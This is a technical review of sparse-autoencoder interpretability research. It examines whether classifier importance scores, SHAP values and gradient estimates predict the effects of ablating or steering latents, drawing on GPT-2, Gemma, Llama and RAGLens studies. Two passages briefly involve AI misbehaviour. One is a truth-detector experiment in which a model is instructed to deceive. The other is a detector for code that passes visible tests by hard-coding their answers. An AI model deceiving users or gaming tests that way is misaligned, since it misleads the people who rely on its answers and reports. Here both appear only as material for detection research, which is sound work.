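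Xie and Al-Moubayed also repeated the all-token experiment on ten random samples of 20 latents, and none of the 150 individual correlations was significant after a pooled correction. They take this as a sign that the results depend on which latents are sampled, but samples of 20 are too small to show that. If the true correlation were 0.26, a sample of that size would reach even the uncorrected significance threshold only about one time in five. The averages over the ten samples were close to the results for all 116 latents, at 0.264 for SHAP's size correlation on the logistic regression and 0.320 for the coefficient's direction correlation. The ten samples overlap, so they aren't a replication, but they don't undermine the main results either.

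### Where the sign went

The logistic regression coefficient predicted the direction of the effects fairly well (correlation 0.410), but the global SHAP score from the same regression did not (−0.054). This score is the mean signed SHAP value, which equals the coefficient multiplied by the difference between two sample averages. The sign of that difference is close to random, so averaging removed the classifier's information about direction.

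The network's SHAP scores have the same problem. With the approximation used in the study, swapping a review with a baseline review reverses the sign of every contribution, so the contributions average out to about zero when both come from the same population. Xie and Al-Moubayed also blame averaging, but they say it loses detail about individual reviews. The simpler explanation is that this average would be near zero for any latent. The study therefore gives little reason to think that SHAP values in general fail to show the direction of a latent's effect.

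A baseline of zero would have avoided this. The global score would then be the coefficient times the latent's average activation, and since activations are never negative, it would have the same sign as the coefficient. A zero baseline also matches ablation, which sets the latent to zero.

The size correlation may partly reflect how strongly each latent usually fires. Suppose two latents have the same coefficient, but one usually fires at 10 and the other at 1. The study pushed the stronger latent ten times as hard, so it would tend to move the readout more. It would also tend to have a larger score, because the random difference between its two averages is larger. Scores and effects could then correlate in size even if the coefficients held no information about GPT-2. This would also explain why the coefficient alone, which doesn't include the latent's usual activation, predicted the size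 of effects so badly.

Xie and Al-Moubayed compared proportional pushes with equal ones, but only on 20 latents. SHAP's size correlation on the logistic regression was −0.083 with proportional pushes and −0.114 with equal ones, and neither figure is precise enough to settle the question. A better check would test, without using a classifier, how well each latent's average activation predicts the size of its effect. For steering, the classifier's prediction is the coefficient times the push, so that product would be the natural score to compare with the effects.

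### Active and silent latents

A global score is the same for every review, while a local score depends on which latents fire. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared the two on 100 reviews. For each review, they took the 20 latents with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest global scores, ablated each one, and correlated both kinds of score with the effects.

Activity is an obvious confounder because it affects both a latent's score and the effect of ablating it, which can create a correlation between the two. Ablating a silent latent has no effect. The local list contains mostly active latents, whereas many on the global list are silent in any given review. Local scores can therefore correlate better with ablation effects just by reflecting which latents are active. Xie and Al-Moubayed controlled for this by repeating the comparison with only the active latents. The table gives average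 SHAP correlations over the 100 reviews.

| Classifier | Latents included | Size, local | Size, global | Direction, local | Direction, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | All candidates | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.135 | −0.158 |
| Logistic regression | Active only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural network | All candidates | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Neural network | Active only | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

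When all candidates were included, local scores predicted size better than global scores in all 100 reviews. Among active latents alone, local scores did no better than global scores for the logistic regression and did worse for the network. The local scores therefore predicted size mostly by separating active latents from inactive ones.

If the share of active candidates is similar in all reviews, it can cause most of the average gap between local and global scores and still explain little of how that gap varies between reviews. The paper's finding that the share explained only 2% to 8% of this variation therefore doesn't rule it out as the main cause of the gap. Removing the silent latents tests this more directly.

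Activity doesn't fully explain the size correlation, though. In another control, Xie and Al-Moubayed kept all the candidates and adjusted for how strongly each latent fired. Local scores still had a size correlation of 0.184 for the logistic regression and 0.150 for the network.

Local scores still matched direction better than global scores after silent latents were removed, and the paper treats this as one of its two solid findings. However, the local correlations are small, and most of the gap comes from the negative global correlations. All 100 reviews share a single list of global scores, whose signs depend on one sample of baseline reviews. If that sample gave a few influential latents the wrong sign, the error would recur across reviews. The paper's p-values, as low as $10^{-16}$, account for variation in the choice of reviews but not in the choice of baseline sample. Recomputing the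 global scores with new baseline reviews would show whether the global correlation stays negative.

Local scores mostly avoid the sign problem. An active latent is usually above its average activation, because that average includes many zeros. Its local score then has the same sign as its coefficient.

### Edits with a known effect

A low correlation could mean that the scores are bad or that the experiment can't detect good ones. To tell these apart, Xie and Al-Moubayed built minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in one controlled way. They made some by taking reviews with exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words and deleting that word. They made others by adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences.

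They first checked whether the readout moved in the expected direction. They then used the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well the scores separated randomly chosen latents from those whose activation had changed. Finally, they ablated latents in the edited text and correlated the effects with the scores.

| Measure | Word deleted | Clause added |
|---|---|---|
| Readout moved as expected | 77% | 70% |
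| AUC, local SHAP | 0.520 | 0.792 |
| AUC, global SHAP | 0.509 | 0.792 |
| AUC, coefficients | 0.503 | 0.610 |
| Correlation with effects, local SHAP | 0.254 | 0.536 |
| Correlation with effects, global SHAP | 0.163 | 0.458 |
| Correlation with effects, coefficients | −0.099 | 0.167 |

The readout detects changes in sentiment, but not reliably. When the text contained a known change in sentiment, the difference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved the wrong way in about a quarter of cases. This noise would also weaken the correlations in the main experiment, so the true correlation between scores and effects may be somewhat higher than 0.26.

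Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that scores are more reliable for showing that a feature has influence than for showing that it has none. They suggest that a deletion changes many latents, each by too little to detect, and warn against treating an ablation with no effect as proof that no latent carries the information.

The position of the edit could also explain the asymmetry. The added clause always comes at the end of the text, where the study records its activations, so it can change them a great deal. A deleted word usually comes earlier, and the last token often stays the same. Swapping the two texts in the existing pairs could separate the two explanations, because an added clause would become a deletion. If the AUC stayed high after the swap, the position of the edit would be the cause.

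Global scores also reached 0.792, although they are the same for every sentence and so can't contain any information about what a particular edit added. They probably reached it because latents with large global scores tend to be active and variable, so they change more than random latents after almost any edit. Local scores correlated more strongly with effects than global scores did on both kinds of edit, which is better evidence for local scores than the 0.792.

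### Labels, layers and larger models

The study's classifiers learned the sentiment labels in SST-2, but its readout measured GPT-2's preference between two words, and GPT-2 may use different features for each. The study also covers only one small model at one layer. Nobody seems to have repeated it on a larger model, but several papers test parts of it.

Guo and colleagues removed the mismatch over labels by using the model's own log-probability of the answer as the target. For each latent, they used linear regression to predict this log-probability from the latent's direction at the last token. They then used the slope to predict the effects of steering or ablation. They worked with GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and simple arithmetic.

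The slopes were far too large. When the team selected latents by the size of their slopes and steered them slightly, the model's response was typically 130 to 400 times smaller than predicted. For ablations that had any effect, the regression predicted the right sign in only 17% to 35% of cases. This rate could fall below 50% because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. For about a third of the latents on GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the model's gradient predicted a real effect but the regression predicted almost none, mostly because those latents never fire at the last token.

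A gradient from the language model itself did much better. If $\nabla_t m$ is the slope of the readout with respect to the activation at token $t$, the predicted effect of ablating latent $i$ is

$$\Delta_i \approx -\sum_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_i^\top \nabla_t m .$$

This prediction had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases. Apart from the minus sign, it is gradient times input with a baseline of zero, applied to the language model instead of a classifier. The scoring formula alone therefore does not explain the poor predictions in these experiments. But for most latents, the gradient estimate was off by more than half the true effect once the team steered at five times the latent's maximum activation.

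These regressions each use a single latent, so they aren't stacked classifiers. But they show that a classifier's weights can fail to predict the effects of interventions even when the classifier is trained to predict the model's own output instead of external labels.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for scores that include activations. The researchers started with a known direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations that separates true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. They measured how closely each of 16,384 latents aligned with this direction, then ablated sets of 16 latents while the model, instructed to deceive, judged statements true or false.

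| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the truth detector, including activation | 17.6% |
| High on both alignment and the model's gradient | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the truth detector | 6.1% |
| Size of the model's gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Alignment, like a raw coefficient, gives the change in the detector's output per unit of the latent's activation. Taking activation into account almost tripled the effect on the model's answers. The gradient did badly for Tiwari and colleagues because they ranked latents by its average size alone, so a latent could rank high without ever firing. It did well for Guo and colleagues because they multiplied it by the activation that the ablation removes.

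After the ablations, the model still answered every question with "True" or "False", so the flips don't come from a broken model. But the model didn't become more honest. In one run with the set chosen on both criteria, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The result covers only one model, layer and task.

The choice of layer could matter as much as the choice of score. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov scored latents in two Gemma 2 models on how well the tokens they fire on match the tokens their directions promote, and on how much steering raises the probability of the promoted tokens. Latents rarely scored high on both. In early layers they mostly tracked the input, in late layers they mostly affected the output, and in the middle both scores were low. One early latent fired on "primary", but steering it only made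 the model repeat "school". Layer 7 is just past the middle of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, so a later layer might give larger and more predictable effects, but nobody has tested this with a stacked classifier.

Other ways of choosing latents from their activations have produced similar mismatches. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten latents that respond to people's names and found a correlation of −0.56 between a latent's selectivity and the effect of ablating it, though with so few latents this could be chance. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) ablated 300 latents chosen partly for their correlation with a measure of correctness, and found negligible effects for individual latents. When effects are that small, their ranking is largely noise, so no score could predict it well.

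Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested whole sets of latents on steering tasks that included sentiment. They compared the 100 latents with the highest statistical scores against 32 sets that kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from the next 100. Some of the random sets steered better. A few wins in 32 attempts are unsurprising, but they suggest that rank matters little below the top of the list. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, built their own directions for chosen concepts instead of using an SAE's. Across ten models and 15 tasks, activation-based directions were the best detectors, and gradient-based directions changed behaviour most.

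### Classifiers that predict wrong answers

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of a stacked classifier on newer models. They trained L1 classifiers on latents from Gemma 3 1B and 4B to predict errors on eight multiple-choice datasets. They dropped latents that depended strongly on the answer letter, the prompt's wording, the order of the options or superficial properties of the text. From the rest, they kept 55 whose directions were relevant to the choice between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. They ablated and steered each of these and compared the results with those for randomly chosen active latents.

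When the team edited the latents across the question or the answer options, the selected latents shifted the margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one by 0.187 on average, and the random ones shifted it by 0.146. Editing the selected latents corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random ones. Both differences are statistically reliable but tiny. At the final token of the prompt, the selected latents had less effect than the random ones (0.154 against 0.237). The direction of the effects also changed when the team reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

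The team ran the same test on a version of *HalluSAE*, a method that uses SAE latents to detect hallucinations. Intervening on the latents its classifier used shifted the final-token margin by 1.76, more than seven times as much as intervening on random latents. Yet these interventions turned wrong answers into right ones no more often than random ones did: 5 of 3,650 (0.14%), compared with 18 of 9,950 (0.18%).

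Nourbakhsh and colleagues also report that 95.5% of the latents in this classifier failed their check for superficial cues. The check is strict, since a latent fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four measures. If the measures were independent, 59% of all latents would fail, which is still far below 95.5%.

The large shift in the margin is weak evidence for the classifier's scores. Before the classifier assigns any weights, the method selects latents whose directions point towards particular answer letters, so these latents would probably move the margin whatever scores they received. The selected latents also fire on a median of 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the random latents, so the comparison doesn't control for how often latents fire.

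## Why a feature that predicts a behaviour may not cause it

In the earlier example of an activation with two equal coordinates, a regression on the first coordinate has a slope of 1, but steering that coordinate does not change the output. Guo and colleagues write the example as

$$H = (X, X), \qquad F(x) = x_2 ,$$

where $H$ is the activation, $X$ is a number that varies from text to text, and $F$ is the model's output.

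### What observation cannot settle

Collecting more texts would not reveal the mistake. For any number $t$, the function

$$F_t(x) = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_2$$

also gives $X$ whenever the two coordinates are equal. All of these functions would produce the same dataset, the same regression slope and the same importance scores. Yet steering the first coordinate up by one unit changes the output by $t$, which could be 0, 1 or −50.

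Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. The activations in a dataset differ from one another only in certain directions. Let $V$ be the set of all combinations of those differences, $x_0$ one of the observed activations, and $\zeta$ any vector perpendicular to $V$. The function

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_0)$$

has the same output as $F$ on every observed activation, because the added term is zero there. But if an intervention changes the activation by $\bar{u}$ on average, its average effect under $F_\zeta$ is larger by $\bar{u}^\top\zeta$. Unless $\bar{u}$ lies entirely within $V$, some choice of $\zeta$ makes the average effect any number at all. In the two-coordinate example, $V$ is the line on which the coordinates are equal, and $\zeta$ is $t$ times $(1,-1)$.

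The result applies to every statistic computed only from activations and outputs, including correlations, differences between class averages, and the weights and SHAP values of a stacked classifier. The data can't establish that such scores are right without an assumption about the model's later layers or an experiment on them. The result doesn't show that the scores are usually wrong.

In Guo and colleagues' data, more than 99.9% of the typical steering edit lay outside $V$. A high figure was expected, because each group had at most eleven prompts, so $V$ had at most ten dimensions out of thousands and almost any direction would have fallen outside it. With enough varied prompts, $V$ could fill the whole space, and the construction would no longer work. Even then, a function that curves between the observed points could match all of them and still have different slopes.

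### Three sources of disagreement

Anyone who has the model itself can measure its slopes directly. The gradient $\nabla F$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate of the activation, and computing it takes one backward pass through the model per text. If an intervention changes the activation by $\Delta(H)$, the gradient's estimate of its average effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

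The regression makes a competing prediction, $\rho$, which is its slope times the average change in the feature. Guo and colleagues prove that the two differ by exactly three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e .$$

Each term has one small example. In the table, the values in the first and third rows are equally likely, and the last column gives the average change in the output from the full edit.

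| Activation | Output | Edit | Regression, $\rho$ | Gradient, $\alpha$ | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $(X,X)$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to the first coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Stein residual, $s$, comes from curvature. A regression fits a straight line across different texts, while the gradient measures the slope at each text. In the first row, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but $x^3$ has a slope of 3 at both. The residual is zero if the output is a linear function of the activation or if the activations follow a normal distribution, but sparse activations are far from normal.

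The omitted-variable term, $c$, comes from features that change together. When the first coordinate rises in natural text, the second rises too, so the first coordinate's regression coefficient includes the effect of both. But an edit changes only the first coordinate. This is another case of the difference between a filter and a pattern. A concept split across several latents can cause the same error.

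The edit-gradient covariance, $e$, arises only if the size of the edit varies between texts. Steering avoids it by adding the same amount to every text, but ablation removes more where a latent fires more strongly. In the third row, the average edit is −1 and the average slope is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives an effect of −0.5. The gradient's estimate is −1 because the whole edit happens at the point where the slope is 1.

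In the third row, the regression predicts the effect of the ablation exactly, because ablation moves the activation from 2 to 0 and the regression line passes through both points. The gradient's estimate is twice the actual effect. A gap between $\rho$ and $\alpha$ therefore doesn't always mean the regression is wrong, and the only way to find out which is closer to the actual effect is to run the intervention.

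### How large the gap is in real models

Guo and colleagues tested four GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama models across eleven tasks, using one SAE per model. They ran each regression on prompts with the same answer and length, because otherwise it would mostly have reflected differences in answer and length.

For steering, the gradient's estimate was a median of 2.8% to 4.6% of the regression coefficient, depending on the model. The measured effects of small pushes matched the gradient's estimate almost perfectly. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each typically between 40% and 92% of the coefficient's size.

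A coefficient can also look too large because of sampling noise. To check this, Guo and colleagues simulated data in which the true coefficient equalled the gradient's estimate. The median ratio in these simulations was about 7% to 23%, and none of the 20,000 simulations for each model gave a median as low as the one in the real data. The gap is less certain for individual latents, since it was statistically reliable in only 227 of 756 combinations of latent and task. The regression also often had the right sign, matching the gradient's estimate in 114 of the 141 combinations where both were reliably different from zero.

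The regression predicted the sign of ablation's effect correctly only 17% to 35% of the time, against 91% to 97% for the gradient, partly because predictions of zero counted as wrong. In 213 of the 548 combinations where the gradient predicted a real effect, the latent never fired at the last token, so the regression predicted no effect. In the 331 combinations where the regression did predict a noticeable change, its sign matched the gradient's 217 times, or about two-thirds of the time, which is better than its overall rate but still unreliable.

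Using the whole prompt doesn't solve the problem. When Guo and colleagues averaged each latent over all tokens, as some stacked classifiers do, the regressions rarely missed an edit altogether. But the effects they predicted were roughly 3 to 18 times as large as the gradient's, and had a different sign in 16% to 54% of cases.

### Where gradient estimates fail

A gradient is the slope at the current activation, so it predicts the effect of an edit less accurately as the edit gets larger. When Guo and colleagues pushed each latent by its highest observed activation, the real effect differed from the gradient estimate by more than half the estimate's size for 4% to 24% of latents, depending on the model. When they pushed five times as far, the share rose to between 65% and 74%.

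Estimated effects also rank latents less accurately as steering gets stronger. In 28 combinations of model and task, the team checked whether the latent with the largest estimated effect also had the largest real effect per unit of steering. It did in all 28 for small pushes, in 16 for pushes of one maximum activation, and in only 5 for pushes of five times that size. Picking a latent at random would succeed in about 3.

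Ablation usually makes smaller edits than this, but the accuracy of the estimates varies by model. Within a task, the average correlation between estimated and real ablation effects was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models. The gradient therefore predicts the direction of an ablation's effect more reliably than its size.

The team also used gradients to choose sets of up to ten latents, then ablated each set on new prompts. In all 28 combinations, ablating these sets changed the average log-probability of the answer more than ablating sets chosen by correlation or by regression coefficient. The gradient-chosen sets also had a larger effect in 23 of 28 combinations than sets chosen by the statistical importance score used to rank the latents in the Turkish example, but the confidence interval for that comparison included zero, and the result was reversed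 on Gemma-2-2B.

This comparison favours the gradient because its sets were chosen to have the largest combined effect in one direction, which is what the test measured. The other methods ignored direction, so their sets could contain latents whose effects cancelled each other out.

### From single latents to joint classifiers

A stacked classifier fits many latents at once, which could help separate two features that usually occur together. If they sometimes differ, a joint regression can use those cases to estimate which one matters, but it can't separate features that never differ. In the two-coordinate example, a regression on both coordinates with an L2 penalty would give each a weight of about 0.5, although their true effects are 0 and 1. Adding latents also doesn't remove the error from curvature or from anything the latents leave out.

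Guo and colleagues' proof that observation can't show whether a feature causes a behaviour also applies to joint classifiers. The ratios and signs they measured don't apply, because those come from regressions on one latent at a time, but two of their other results are relevant.

The statistical importance score in the Turkish example was based on a joint regression with 329 to 679 latents, depending on the model. It gave the top rank to the latent with the largest response to a small push in only 4 of the 28 combinations, barely more than chance. The Turkish example shows how this can happen. Ablating its top-ranked latent changed the activation four times as much as ablating the latent ranked 23rd, but in a direction that hardly affected the answer. The score also redistributes credit among correlated latents, so these results aren't a direct test of a joint classifier's weights.

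The other result shows how much a weight depends on the other inputs. The team took regressions that used a latent's value at the last token and added its values at other tokens, for 6 to 18 inputs in total. The last-token coefficient changed sign in 108 of 361 cases. Adding inputs to the regression doesn't change the effect of steering at the last token, so in those 108 cases the coefficient's sign must have failed to match the direction of that effect in at least one of the two regressions.

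The film-review experiment on GPT-2 remains the closest test of a joint classifier's own scores, and the correlations it found were weak.

### A truth detector split into latents

Tiwari and colleagues approach the question from the other end. They ask which latents account for the output of their truth detector, which works on raw activations. The detector is a single direction $\mathbf{w}$, and its output is $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}$ for the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token and layer 20. Apart from a constant and the reconstruction error, the SAE splits this output into one part per latent:

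$$\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} \approx \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{d}_i).$$

This has the same form as a stacked classifier. Each latent contributes its activation times a weight $c_i = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{d}_i$, which measures how closely the latent's direction aligns with the detector's.

The team ranked the latents by the size of $c_i$ and, separately, by the average size of the model's gradient. The gradient here is the change in the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False" per unit of a latent's activation. The texts were statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements.

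The rankings shared 2 of their top 16 latents (about 0.02 expected by chance), 7 of their top 50 (0.15), 12 of their top 100 (0.6) and 22 of their top 200 (2.4). The overlap is far above chance, but almost nine-tenths of each list is missing from the other. The rank correlation over all latents was 0.10.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated latents near the top of both rankings, latents near the top of the detector's ranking only, and random latents, leaving the reconstruction error in place. Ablating 16 of the latents that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the detector flipped about 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%.

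The difference was smaller when the team chose latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared latents still flipped more answers than detector-only latents (12.2% against 8.5%), but some of the original gap may have come from choosing and testing on the same data.

#### Why including activation helped

In the earlier comparison of sets of 16 latents, the most effective set was the one chosen by contribution, including activation. To find it, the team gave each latent an adjustable weight $a_i$ between 0 and 1 and trained the weights so that

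$$\sum_i a_i f_i c_i$$

reproduced the detector's output, with a penalty on the sum of the $a_i$. They then kept the 16 latents with the largest $a_i$. Only three of these were among the 16 most aligned latents.

Removing the detector's whole direction from the activation flipped 18.1% of answers, barely more than the 17.6% for these 16 latents. This case is unusually favourable for importance scores because the model uses the direction that the detector found. If a detector relied on something the model doesn't use, as in the two-coordinate example, taking activation into account wouldn't help.

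The size of the edit doesn't explain how many answers flipped. The 16 most aligned latents made up 13.9% of the activation's length and the 16 shared ones 5.7%, yet the shared ones flipped twice as many answers. The aligned latents also changed the detector's output more, by a relative 0.16 compared with 0.05 for the shared ones. But the most effective set changed the detector's output by 0.40, more than any other set of 16. This contradicts Tiwari and colleagues' description of effects on the detector and effects on behaviour as running in opposite directions.

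Ablating more latents doesn't always have a larger effect. The flip rate rose to 31% when the team ablated 96 shared latents, then fell to 10% at 126, because the last ones pushed the answer the other way. This drop can't be predicted from a ranking by size alone.

Liu and colleagues are more positive about alignment, having found that latents with directions similar to a classifier's tend to be about equally effective for steering. The kind of intervention may explain the difference. Steering adds a latent's direction whether or not the latent is active, but ablation only removes what is already there, so ablating a well-aligned latent that rarely fires has little effect.

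#### Two warnings from the appendix

Tiwari and colleagues also tried a logistic regression on the raw activations, the most common kind of detector. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% however strongly they penalised large weights, but the top 30 latents changed with the penalty. They compared the list from an unpenalised regression with the lists from three increasingly strong penalties. The proportion of the combined entries that appeared in both lists was 62%, then 43%, then 7%. The team dropped this detector because it had no definite set of important latents. This is a problem for anyone explaining a stacked classifier, because the lists can't all rank latents by their effect on the model, and accuracy is almost no help in choosing between them.

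In a separate check, the team examined a detector trained on Qwen3-8B activations to flag code that passes visible tests by hard-coding their answers. The SAE's latents contributed 26% of the detector's margin, and the reconstruction error contributed the other 74%. Ablating 50 important latents changed 32.7% of the detector's predictions when it ran on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it ran on the real activations. Researchers should therefore measure how much of a detector's output the latents reproduce before splitting it into latents.

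### RAGLens and the latent for unsupported numbers

RAGLens shows how a latent can predict a behaviour and have the opposite effect on it. Xiong and colleagues ran a language model on the source documents, the question and the answer, and pooled its latents over the answer. They kept the 1,000 latents with the highest mutual information with the class label, which is how much a latent's value reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is faithful. The additive model is then

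$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{1000} g_j(z_j),$$

in which each curve $g_j$ is a series of up to 32 steps built from small decision trees. The AUC of 0.84 given earlier comes from the RAGTruth benchmark.

Neither the selection nor the fitting measures what a latent does to the language model. For latents that rarely fire, Xiong and colleagues show that the mutual information is approximately

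$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{T(\Delta p)^2}{\bar{p}} .$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of unfaithful answers, $T$ is the number of tokens, $\bar{p}$ is the latent's average firing rate per token, and $\Delta p$ is the difference in that rate between unfaithful and faithful answers. A latent therefore ranks high if it fires at different rates on the two kinds of answer, whatever the reason.

Latent 22790 of Llama-3.1-8B tends to fire just before an unsupported number or date, for example on "of" in "at the age of". When it fires, the predicted risk of hallucination rises. Xiong and colleagues set its activation to three different values at such points and let the model continue. The sources in these examples didn't mention an age or a release date.

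| Text so far | Latent at −20 | Latent at 0 | Latent at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at the age of" | "30" | "25" | "an unspecified age" |
| "scheduled to be released in" | "2016" | "the future" | "an unspecified time frame" |

Artificially increasing the latent's activation made the model more cautious. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the latent reflects an internal signal that a number or date may be unsupported, and that strengthening this signal encourages a more faithful answer. If so, the latent can predict unsupported answers while helping to prevent them, just as fire engines indicate a fire but help limit the damage.

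This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper shows two chosen examples for this latent, with no random latents for comparison and no unedited continuation. The value of −20 could never occur naturally, since this SAE's activations can't be negative. Both cautious answers also contain the word "unspecified", so the latent's direction may just promote vague wording. Forcing the latent up when the source does give an age would help distinguish the two explanations, because a more faithful model would state the age, while a vaguer one would still call it unspecified.

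On either explanation, the positive score correctly describes how the detector uses the latent but is a misleading guide to the latent's effect on the model. Someone who took the score to mean that the latent causes hallucinations might ablate it to prevent them, and could make them more frequent.

Timing also limits what a latent can cause. A latent in Llama2-13B that detects invented opening hours usually fires only after the model has started writing the false detail. The latent can be used to flag the error, but its natural activation comes too late to have caused it.

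Xiong and colleagues have better evidence about what their latents respond to. Another latent in Llama-3.1-8B fired on an answer that gave 245–250°F as the "soft ball" stage of cooked sugar, but the source gave that range for the "firm ball" stage. When the team edited the source to agree with the answer, the activation on those tokens dropped, as it did in two similar cases. This supports the description "numbers not grounded in the source", but the team kept the answer fixed, so the test can't show whether the latent affects what the model writes.

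#### Text from another model

The detectors also work on text that their own language model didn't write. A detector built on Llama2-7B's latents reached an AUC of 0.83 on AggreFact, a collection of summaries by models such as T5, BART and PEGASUS. Llama2-7B's latents can't have caused the errors in that text, so the importance scores explain only how the detector judged the summaries. The small Gemma 2 model's latents likewise predicted a larger model's success that they can't have caused.

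The same problem affects latent 22790. RAGTruth is older than Llama 3.1, so the detector learned that latent's curve from answers that other models generated and Llama-3.1-8B only processed. The forced continuations are the only evidence in which Llama-3.1-8B, the model that contains the latent, generated the text itself.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

If high activation on relevant text is a poor guide to a latent's effect, a researcher can measure the effect first. Arad and colleagues do this with an output score that takes one run of the model per latent. They find the 20 tokens that the latent's direction most promotes, then steer the latent strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". For the promoted token that the model ranks highest, let $p$ be its probability, $r$ its rank and $N$ the size of the vocabulary. The score is the increase in

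$$\Big(1-\frac{r}{N}\Big)\,p$$

caused by steering. One latent in Gemma 2 scored 0.81 because steering it made the model write about hair, although "hair" was not among the tokens that activated it most strongly.

Dropping latents with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The steered texts then contained about 0.4 more promoted tokens on average, up from an average of between 0.5 and 0.6. Dropping the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because the score and the outcome both depend on the same promoted tokens.

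AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent check. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier results for SAEs. Their score was 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, compared with the previously published 0.191, and 0.470 at a later layer, compared with 0.140. However, their setup scored 0.293 and 0.387 without any filtering, so filtering by output score improved the results only 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. The rest of the improvement came from other differences in the setup. Prompting the model scored about 1.07 at both layers.

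The output score is also limited as a way to explain a classifier because it measures whether a latent strongly and recognisably affects some tokens, and that effect may not be related to the behaviour being studied. For example, the hair latent would pass the filter even in a study of film reviews. A gradient of "wonderful" minus "awful" is more specific, if the researcher multiplies it by the latent's activation and confirms the largest effects with real ablations.

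A latent's effect can also differ between texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated the same latents of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and measured how the model's logits changed. Few latents pushed the logits in one consistent direction. Latents involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, had somewhat more regular effects, though usually along several directions. Latents involved in copying words from the prompt had scattered effects, as expected, since a latent that helps the model copy should favour a different word whenever the text to be copied changes. No single signed score can describe what such a latent does, even if it is important in every prompt.

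A description of when a latent fires may also fail to describe its effect on the output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied latents that fire when a model describes itself as an AI. Steering them produced a contemplative voice in Qwen3-1.7B and a collective "we" in Gemma-2-2B. They also found three latents that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated control tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the answers to placeholder text. Ablating one latent can therefore show no effect even when the model depends on the group it belongs to.
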